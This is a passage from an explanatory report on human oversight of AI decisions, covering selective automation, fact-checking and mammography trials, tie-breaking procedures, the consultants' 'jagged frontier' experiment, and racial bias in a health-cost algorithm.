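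These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

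In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues against relying on requirements for human oversight. He says that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and if the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the reviewer. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

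The experiments described earlier give his first point considerable support, though some reviewers, such as the hotline staff in Allegheny County, did catch bad scores. His second point, about how institutions behave, depends on what they would do without the mandate. A rule that lets an agency keep using a flawed algorithm by adding a reviewer does harm if the agency would otherwise abandon the algorithm, but it may prevent some errors if the agency would otherwise run it with no reviewer.

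Mandates also have purposes other than accuracy. Faas and colleagues' ethical reasons for oversight include accountability and preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. A named official can be required to give reasons and can face consequences for a careless decision. Oversight also lets applicants contest a decision, because they can tell the reviewer about a fact that the AI didn't have, and the reviewer can change the result. People may see a refusal as more legitimate if somebody has listened to them.

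Those benefits require a reviewer with real power. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to tell when she should, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. If a rushed officer approves everything, the applicant has someone to complain to but no better chance of a correct decision. Holding that officer responsible also punishes her for conditions her employer set. If she gets the blame only when she overrides the AI, she will follow it more closely.

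People can have a way to contest an AI's decisions without someone reviewing every case. Suppose a bank has 25 hours of staff time for 1,000 refusals. Reviewing them all would allow 90 seconds for each. If 5% of applicants appeal and staff review only those 50 cases, each gets half an hour, which is enough to hear the applicant's explanation and check a document. But people who were wrongly refused may not know that the AI made a mistake, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to appeal.

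## Deciding which cases to automate and which to send to people

An organisation that can't give every case a proper review can let the AI decide some cases alone and save its reviewers for the rest. The simplest rule for this selective automation is to send each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. Suppose a person and an AI could each handle the same 1,000 cases, which are of two kinds:

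| | Cases | AI would get right | Person would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 570 (95%) | 510 (85%) |
| Unusual | 400 | 260 (65%) | 288 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 798 (79.8%) |

Giving the AI the routine cases and the person the unusual ones gets 858 of the 1,000 cases right. A manager who compared only the averages would give everything to the AI and get 830 right. With the split, nobody has to weigh advice, and the person handles 400 cases instead of 1,000.

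To apply this rule, the organisation has to predict the person's errors as well as the AI's, so the AI's confidence alone isn't enough. If the person were right in only 60% of the unusual cases, the AI should handle those too, even though it gets more than a third of them wrong. Maithra Raghu and colleagues worked on this problem, which computer scientists call algorithmic triage, in 2019. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag studied a version called learning to defer, in which developers train an AI to either answer a case or pass it to an expert. Such an AI can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard, because the mistakes it would make on the cases it passes on do no harm.

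### What changes when the easy cases are gone

Triage research generally assumes that a person will be as accurate on a given case after the AI has taken the others as she was before. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, argue that this is a mistake, because people change their expectations and their effort when the mix of cases changes. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.)

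They illustrate this with data from a fact-checking experiment in which about 65% of the statements were true. Suppose a system automatically accepts any statement that the AI rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing the AI's rating. When people in the experiment judged all the statements, they were right about 61.2% of the ones the system would have left to them. Agarwal and colleagues predict that accuracy on these same statements would rise to 65.3% if people knew the system had already removed the likely truths, because they would have less reason to answer "true" when in doubt.

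The change helps in this example, but only if people know what the system has removed, because the prediction assumes they know what share of the remaining statements are true. A loan officer who is not told that the AI has already approved the safest applicants would have to work it out from defaults years later.

### Measuring people's accuracy at each AI probability

Agarwal and colleagues' method takes account of this response. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people get right when they see x. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The rule is then to automate a case if

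max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

Under this rule, a reviewer who combined evidence perfectly would keep every case, because she could always do at least as well as the AI by following its advice. Automation raises accuracy only where people who have seen the AI's probability do worse than they would by copying it.

To measure V, the researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages. Next to each statement, participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. The researchers had recalibrated these probabilities against the known answers. Participants could search online, and they saw the correct answer after each judgement. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20.

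Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. But the two were good at different statements:

| AI's probability (x) | Right if the AI decides | Right if people decide after seeing x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People did better when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI did better outside that range. It is therefore best to automate the statements the AI is fairly sure about and leave the rest to people.

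### Whether to show people the AI's probability

V also indicates how much information people should see. Suppose they judge equal numbers of statements rated 0.24 and 0.81. If they see the ratings, they get 73% and 79% right, or 76% on average. If they know only that the average rating is about 0.53, they should get about 63% right, based on the table. Hiding the ratings would lower accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

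V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. In that case, grouping cases with different AI probabilities can't raise accuracy, and the best policy is to show people the exact probability for every case they keep. The measured curve was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. Convexity would fail if people relaxed so much when the AI was fairly confident that their accuracy fell. Hiding some of the AI's confidence could then help. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters and the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans both suggest this possibility.

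The 63% is a prediction that depends on the method's key assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer produced it. For example, people who see 0.7 must do equally well whether the AI rated the statement 0.7 or the designer combined equal numbers of statements rated 0.5 and 0.9. If the assumption holds, a designer can measure V once and use it to predict the results of untested arrangements.

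Agarwal and colleagues tested such predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the clear cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people don't see its probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
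| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation, so it met the stricter benchmark that most combinations of people and AI have failed. Giving people advice on every statement did not meet it, because their accuracy of 72.3% was about one percentage point below what the AI would have scored alone. For the automated statements, the researchers calculated accuracy from the AI's calibrated probabilities.

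When some statements were automated, showing people the AI's probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Probabilities in the middle of the range carry little information. Hiding them also saved time. If automated statements count as taking no time, participants spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement with advice on everything, 20.0 with automation and advice, and 16.0 with automation alone. A better way of combining participants' estimates with the AI's probabilities would not have gained much, because the best statistical blend would have scored 75.3%.

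The assumption failed slightly for unaided people, who scored 1.6 points more than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI had high confidence were also a little easier for people. The average rating therefore understated how well they would do. Partly as a result, advice improved on unaided judgement by about 3.5 points, a little over half of the predicted 6.2. The rest of the shortfall was unrelated to the assumption, as the new participants also did worse than the earlier ones with identical advice. Together, the five predictions missed by more than chance would usually explain (p = 0.01), but none was off by more than 1.6 points, and the researchers still used them to choose the right arrangement.

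### Overconfidence and reduced effort

When the AI was confident, people lost accuracy mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. In the updating model described earlier, they gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, where 1 is correct for both. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the underweighting of the AI.

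The radiologists described earlier, by contrast, gave about the right weight to their own assessments but far too little to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves. If so, telling amateurs how good the AI is would help them little, and feedback on their own mistakes might help more. This hypothesis is based on two experiments with different tasks, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis of overconfidence in advance.

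Participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated 1 than on one it rated 0.5. But the quality of their own information fell noticeably only on statements the AI rated below 0.25. That drop would have reduced their accuracy on those statements by about 2.7 percentage points if they had relied on their own information alone.

### The same calculation with a stronger AI

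A designer who has measured V can estimate the effect of a new AI without recruiting more participants, because only the spread of the AI's probabilities has changed. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
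| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still judge about one statement in seven, but they add only about 0.4 points to the score Sol would get alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Most of the statements sent to them lie near the edge of the range, where people and the AI do about equally well. People would have to judge about 35 statements with Sol for each additional right answer, up from about 20 with GPT-4o.

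The gain is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the official answers. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. It is therefore hard to say whether people add anything on this task. The estimate also assumes that people's accuracy at a given probability is the same for both models, but the statements that are still hard for Sol may be harder for people too.

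These participants had no private information, and Sol could also search online for anything they could find there. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant's employer would have a different V, and her bank would have to measure it. Setting the range separately for more and less accurate participants would have helped little, raising predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

### One radiologist or two

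Triage can also divide up human effort while leaving every case with a person. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening in which an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists also used the AI to help spot cancers.

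*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2% and also gives the detection rates below. The other results come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

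| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* describes the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. There were 82 cases with AI-supported screening and 93 with standard screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded, since the interval's upper limit was 18% worse.

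The evidence that screening found more cancers is stronger, with 338 in the AI group and 262 in the other. The benefit of finding those 76 extra cancers is less clear. If all of them would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. The next screening would probably have found many of them, and finding those sooner may help. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, which counts every cancer found at screening as a success. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

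MASAI also can't separate the effect of changing the number of readers from the effect of helping them spot cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents anchoring at the first reading but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

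Keeping a radiologist on the low-scoring mammograms made sense. In the comparison of software versions, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. If it had cleared every mammogram below 10 by itself, it would have missed the other 12.9%. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%, so a hospital that updates its software should recheck how many readers each score needs.

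According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the researchers cautioned that they had tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists, and were still working on the cost analysis. England has since begun a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

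### A second person to break ties

A mammogram's score determines in advance how many people read it. Another option is to call in a second person only after a person and the AI disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

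The researchers compared tie-breaking with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, false headlines, online reviews and rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27.

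The advantage came from the disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. The table applies the average rates to 1,000 cases.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Cases | Ends right with advice | Ends right with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| AI is wrong | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who receive AI advice mostly stick to their first answer. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but the AI was right more often when the two disagreed. A separate person brought in to settle the disagreement has no earlier answer to defend.

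Tie-breaking doesn't always beat the AI alone, however. Under this procedure, two people together can overrule the AI, but one can't. If p is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and everyone's errors are independent, then the two people rightly overrule the AI in p²(1 − a) of cases and wrongly overrule it in (1 − p)²a. The procedure therefore improves on the AI only if

[p / (1 − p)]² > a / (1 − a).

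For the tie-breaking procedure to beat an AI that is right 85% of the time, each person has to be right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to about 81%. In the dataset of fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI alone would have been better. People who saw explanations with the AI's advice did better than the tie-breaking procedure in only three of 16 comparisons, all from that dataset.

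The comparison with advice somewhat favours tie-breaking, which uses more labour. Tie-breaking needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while advice always needs only one. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra opinion. Berger and colleagues also calculated the results by pairing answers that people had already given, so nobody in the study served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that every case she saw had already caused a disagreement, which might change how she judged it, just as removing the easy statements changes how people check facts.

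An organisation can improve its decisions by choosing accurate tie-breakers. When the researchers paired a less accurate first judge with one of the most accurate people as tie-breaker, the result was 17 points better than when the first judge received AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, it was about one point worse. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and senior doctors settle the disagreements.

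### Unequal costs, shared errors and bad probabilities

The rules above count every error equally, so they can send the wrong cases to people. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 3% chance of having a disease, and missing a case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Clearing all the patients automatically would be right 97% of the time but would miss 30 cases, doing as much harm as 600 false alarms. A doctor who catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients would be right only 95% of the time. But she would miss just 3 cases and raise about 49 false alarms, for a total harm equal to about 109 false alarms.

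If missed cases and false alarms are not equally harmful, an organisation can compare people and the AI on expected harm instead of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method works for other goals as long as the designer can observe the outcome and the key assumption holds for it. The designer would need to know how often people miss cases and raise false alarms at each AI probability. The range of 0.33 to 0.69 applies only when both errors are equally bad.

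Whether tie-breaking works better than advice also depends on how much harm different errors do. In Berger and colleagues' data, tie-breaking was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so tie-breaking was more accurate overall. It would lose that advantage if a final error did about three times as much harm in cases the AI gets wrong as in cases it gets right.

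Shared errors are harder to deal with, because they weaken both methods. If a person had exactly the same evidence as the AI, she would do no better than chance on cases it rated 0.5, so sending them to her would gain nothing. The key assumption would also fail. She would be unsure about a case shown as 0.5 because the AI rated it 0.5, but if the designer had shown 0.5 for a mix of cases the AI rated certainly true and certainly false, she could use the same evidence to tell them apart. In the fact-checking experiment the overlap was small, with correlations between the AI's estimates and those of unaided people of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap may be much larger where the person and the AI read the same scan.

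With tie-breaking, the second person never sees the errors that the AI and the first person share. In the earlier example of an 85% accurate AI and an 80% accurate person, both were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. In a yes-or-no task, they would give the same wrong answer in all 50. Random audits therefore have to include cases where the two agree, as well as those that the AI decides alone.

A badly calibrated AI causes a different problem, because it keeps cases that it should send to people. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 to a group of statements of which only 60% are true. The system automates them with an expected accuracy of 80%, but its actual accuracy is 60%. People shown the correct probability would have got about 65% right. Designers can fix this by recalibrating the AI against known answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. However, they need recent answers, and a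 sudden change in the cases can make the correction wrong before those answers arrive.

Some designers have considered miscalibrating the AI on purpose. Because people under-respond to its advice, showing them 95% when the true probability is 80% might bring their judgement close to the right level. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would be 73.5% with honest probabilities and 74.7% with the best exaggeration, if people believed the exaggerated figures. Once people learnt to discount them, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest probabilities, because exaggeration makes different cases look the same.

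### Where a person has to decide

Some rules forbid leaving a decision to the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement without automation was 2.6 points less accurate than the best one with it. The predicted gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points, so such a rule may reduce accuracy more as AI improves. Accountability or the right to be heard may still justify the rule. Advice remains useful under it, since people did better with advice than without. The three-level rating worked as well as the exact probability, so a simple red, yellow and green display might be enough.

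Tie-breaking suits these settings because at least one person has independently reached every final decision. This gives people a more substantial role than clicking to approve the AI's answer, though it may not satisfy a particular law. It takes more human work than advice, at about 1,340 human judgements per 1,000 cases in the average dataset, compared with 1,000. Where the rules don't require a second human reading of every case, MASAI's approach saves labour and still has a person look at each one.

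A rule may also allow one outcome to be automated but not the other. If a bank may approve loans automatically but a person must decide every refusal, the bank can let the AI approve the safest applicants and send everyone else to officers. It should then tell the officers that the safest applicants have already been approved. Suppose 10% of all applicants would default, and the AI approves the safest half, of whom 2% would. Among the remaining applicants, 18% would default, and an officer who still expected 10% would approve too many of them.

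## Deciding which tasks and goals to give an AI

Before an organisation can assign individual cases to people or an AI, someone has to decide whether the AI should do that kind of task and what it should predict. If either decision is bad, a later reviewer can do little about it.

### What makes a task suitable

A task suits a prediction tool if the organisation can measure the outcome it cares about, has enough comparable past cases, would act differently depending on the prediction, can tolerate the errors, and learns soon enough whether the predictions were right. Each condition can fail even when the others hold. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose asking about conditions like these when deciding whether to build a tool.

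In hiring, the goal is often hard to define. A company that wants an AI to pick good employees has to define "good". *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that use the number of sales for sales representatives and one-year retention for flight attendants. A salesperson who closes many deals but is rude to customers would score well on number of sales but lose the company business later.

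Even a large set of past cases may differ from the cases an AI will be used on. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. But in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to jail too many people. Past treatment can also distort the data. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that gave these patients less care because of the prediction would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

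An accurate prediction may also be the wrong basis for a decision. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast of rain is all you need. A college that wants to stop students dropping out also needs to know whom it can help, since tutoring won't keep a student who is moving to another city. Suppose 100 students each have a 60% risk of leaving, which tutoring would cut to 55%, and another 100 each have a 30% risk, which it would cut to 15%. If the college has 100 tutoring places, giving them to the students at highest risk would keep five more students, while giving them to the other group would keep 15 more.

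Whether errors are tolerable depends on what the organisation does with the prediction. Suppose 100 of 10,000 defendants would commit a violent crime before trial, and a tool flags 40 of them and 10% of the other 9,900. It flags 1,030 people in total, about 96% of whom would not have committed a violent crime. A court could reasonably offer all of them a meeting with a support worker, but it couldn't reasonably jail them.

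Feedback can come too late. A law firm that predicts which graduates will make good partners might wait ten years to check its first predictions, and by then both the job and the applicants would have changed. The firm could check against first promotions sooner, but those reflect what current managers reward.

A language model often produces a report or a recommendation instead of a probability, and there may be no past cases to test it on. The organisation then has to ask whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one before acting on it, and even experienced professionals sometimes can't.

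### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. (Dell'Acqua also ran the experiment with recruiters described earlier.) Each consultant did a first task without AI, then worked with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on how to use it. Good performance could raise their bonuses.

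About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple instructions. Three people graded each answer.

The others advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the materials.

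| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

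On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better work in less time. Those who had scored in the lower half on the first task gained more, but the upper half gained too. When design specialists regraded the answers, the benefit was slightly larger.

On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were less often right, yet their recommendations, even the wrong ones, were more coherent and persuasive. Like a manager reading a real report, the graders who scored coherence didn't know the correct answer. A manager who judged the reports by their arguments would have preferred the group that made more mistakes. Guidance seems to have made errors more common among consultants with GPT-4, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

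Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the brand case right, so they must have corrected its answer or guided it to a better one. The study had no GPT-4-only group, so it can't show whether the consultants improved on the AI's work in the shoe tasks.

The experiment is strong evidence that the same tool can help professionals with one part of their job and harm them in another. It doesn't show how common the harmful tasks are, because it included only one, which the researchers had searched for. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, says in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that it wasn't easy to find a task that GPT-4 would reliably get wrong and consultants would get right.

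### Where the boundary lies now

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "jagged technological frontier" to mean the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm. They call it jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides. The consultants they studied used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, but the study did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). By then, its results were a poor guide to which tasks a current model would get wrong. The researchers warn that any task may move inside the frontier, where AI helps, when a new model comes out.

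Much of the boundary has moved since. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concludes that leading systems have overtaken documented expert performance on a broad range of tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. It finds that people are still measurably better at staying reliable over long pieces of work, producing something genuinely new, judging how confident to be, learning from few examples and doing physical tasks. That list may become outdated as quickly as the limits of GPT-4 did.

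*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. The quality of the AI's own work rose steadily with the computing power used in training, but the quality of work by people using the AI stayed flat from one model generation to the next. The paper attributes this to people no longer improving a piece of work once it seems good enough. If so, a firm that judges a new model only by the work its staff produce with it may not notice that the model has improved. Productivity gains were also smaller on tasks that involve carrying out a procedure than on analysis, which suggests that the benefit of using AI depends on the type of task.

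Organisations therefore need to test the AI on their own tasks, both alone and with staff, and repeat the tests when the model changes. Small tests leave a lot of doubt. If a model gets 45 of 50 past tasks right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The tests also need to include tasks like the brand case, where the obvious evidence points to the wrong answer.

### Why people misjudge what an AI can do

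Most people try an AI on a few tasks and guess how it will do on others, rather than running such tests. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses using questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles. Participants first estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

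For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, a fairly small language model could predict the changes from the text. The researchers used these patterns to work out which questions people would give to various AI models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models could do worse on those questions than the less capable ones, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers.

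In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic, so it gets 100 right and none wrong. Because the second model succeeds at multivariable calculus, she gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she is worse off with the second model, even though it can answer every question the first one can.

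The finding about capable models is based partly on a simulation, since the participants judged unnamed models and didn't give them any tasks. They also saw only one answer at a time, whereas a regular user would have more information.

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the mistake, though. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for an AI too, a tendency they call human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found harder, although their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as they did for a human. They lowered their opinion of the AI more when it failed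 an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether a person or an AI should do a task, and saw after each choice whether it succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones. The best strategy was therefore to give the AI only the hard tasks. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, this would produce 72% success, compared with 66% if the AI did everything.

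When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task and 55% chose the best division of tasks. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. The groups were small, but this suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to expect it to have human strengths and weaknesses.

Projection can also lead people to reject a useful AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave good advice. The mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were stranger, meaning less like mistakes a human would make. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on baby food is a stranger mistake than advice on where to install the seat. Trust fell 75% more after strange answers. Among parents who saw them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link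 to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use is much weaker.

Projecting human difficulty onto an AI misleads people only to the extent that different tasks are hard for the AI. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and both studies would need to be repeated with current models to measure that mismatch. But users can't detect it by considering whether a task seems easy to them.

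### Choosing what the AI should predict

An AI can do its assigned task well and still harm people if the task was a poor substitute for what the organisation wanted. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

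The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Spending can therefore be a misleading measure of illness, even though it seems a reasonable one. Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients studied at a large hospital, the Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more.

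The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those identified this way. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would be 46.5% if patients with the same score were equally sick whatever their race.

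A reviewer checking individual predictions could not have found this error. Suppose a White patient with four chronic conditions and a Black patient with five each have a predicted cost of $12,000, and each then costs exactly that. A doctor reviewing either prediction would find nothing to correct. Someone monitoring thousands of cases would also miss the error if they compared predicted costs with actual costs. SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, says in its slides on the study that the algorithm predicted costs accurately. Finding the error required measuring illness and comparing Black and White patients with the same score.

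Doctors had a chance to compensate, because the hospital asked primary care doctors whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit from the programme. But only 18.2% of the patients in the programme were Black, so the doctors' advice doesn't seem to have made up much of the difference.

Changing the target removed most of the bias on one measure. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new version. The new version predicted a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions, and it reduced the bias by 86% on that measure. Even a target based only on illness could leave some bias, because people who see doctors less often are less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed.

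Somebody has to decide what the programme is for before anyone can judge whether the model is good. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict costs, and the same model might serve it well. For choosing patients, even a perfect measure of illness might not be the right target, because the sickest people aren't necessarily those whom extra care would help most.

### Whether to predict people's futures at all

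Wang and colleagues argue that such problems are typical of what they call predictive optimisation: using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on those predictions. Pretrial risk scores are an example, but an AI that copies teachers' past grades isn't, because it doesn't predict the future. They identified 47 uses from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, in areas such as lending, hiring and child welfare.

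Several of their objections match the failed conditions above: developers predict what they can measure, the data come from different people or circumstances, and knowing who is at risk doesn't tell anyone what would help. Their other objections are that human lives are hard to predict, that people game the system, and that applicants have trouble contesting a decision based on a complicated model. Giving everyone a proper chance to contest decisions would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

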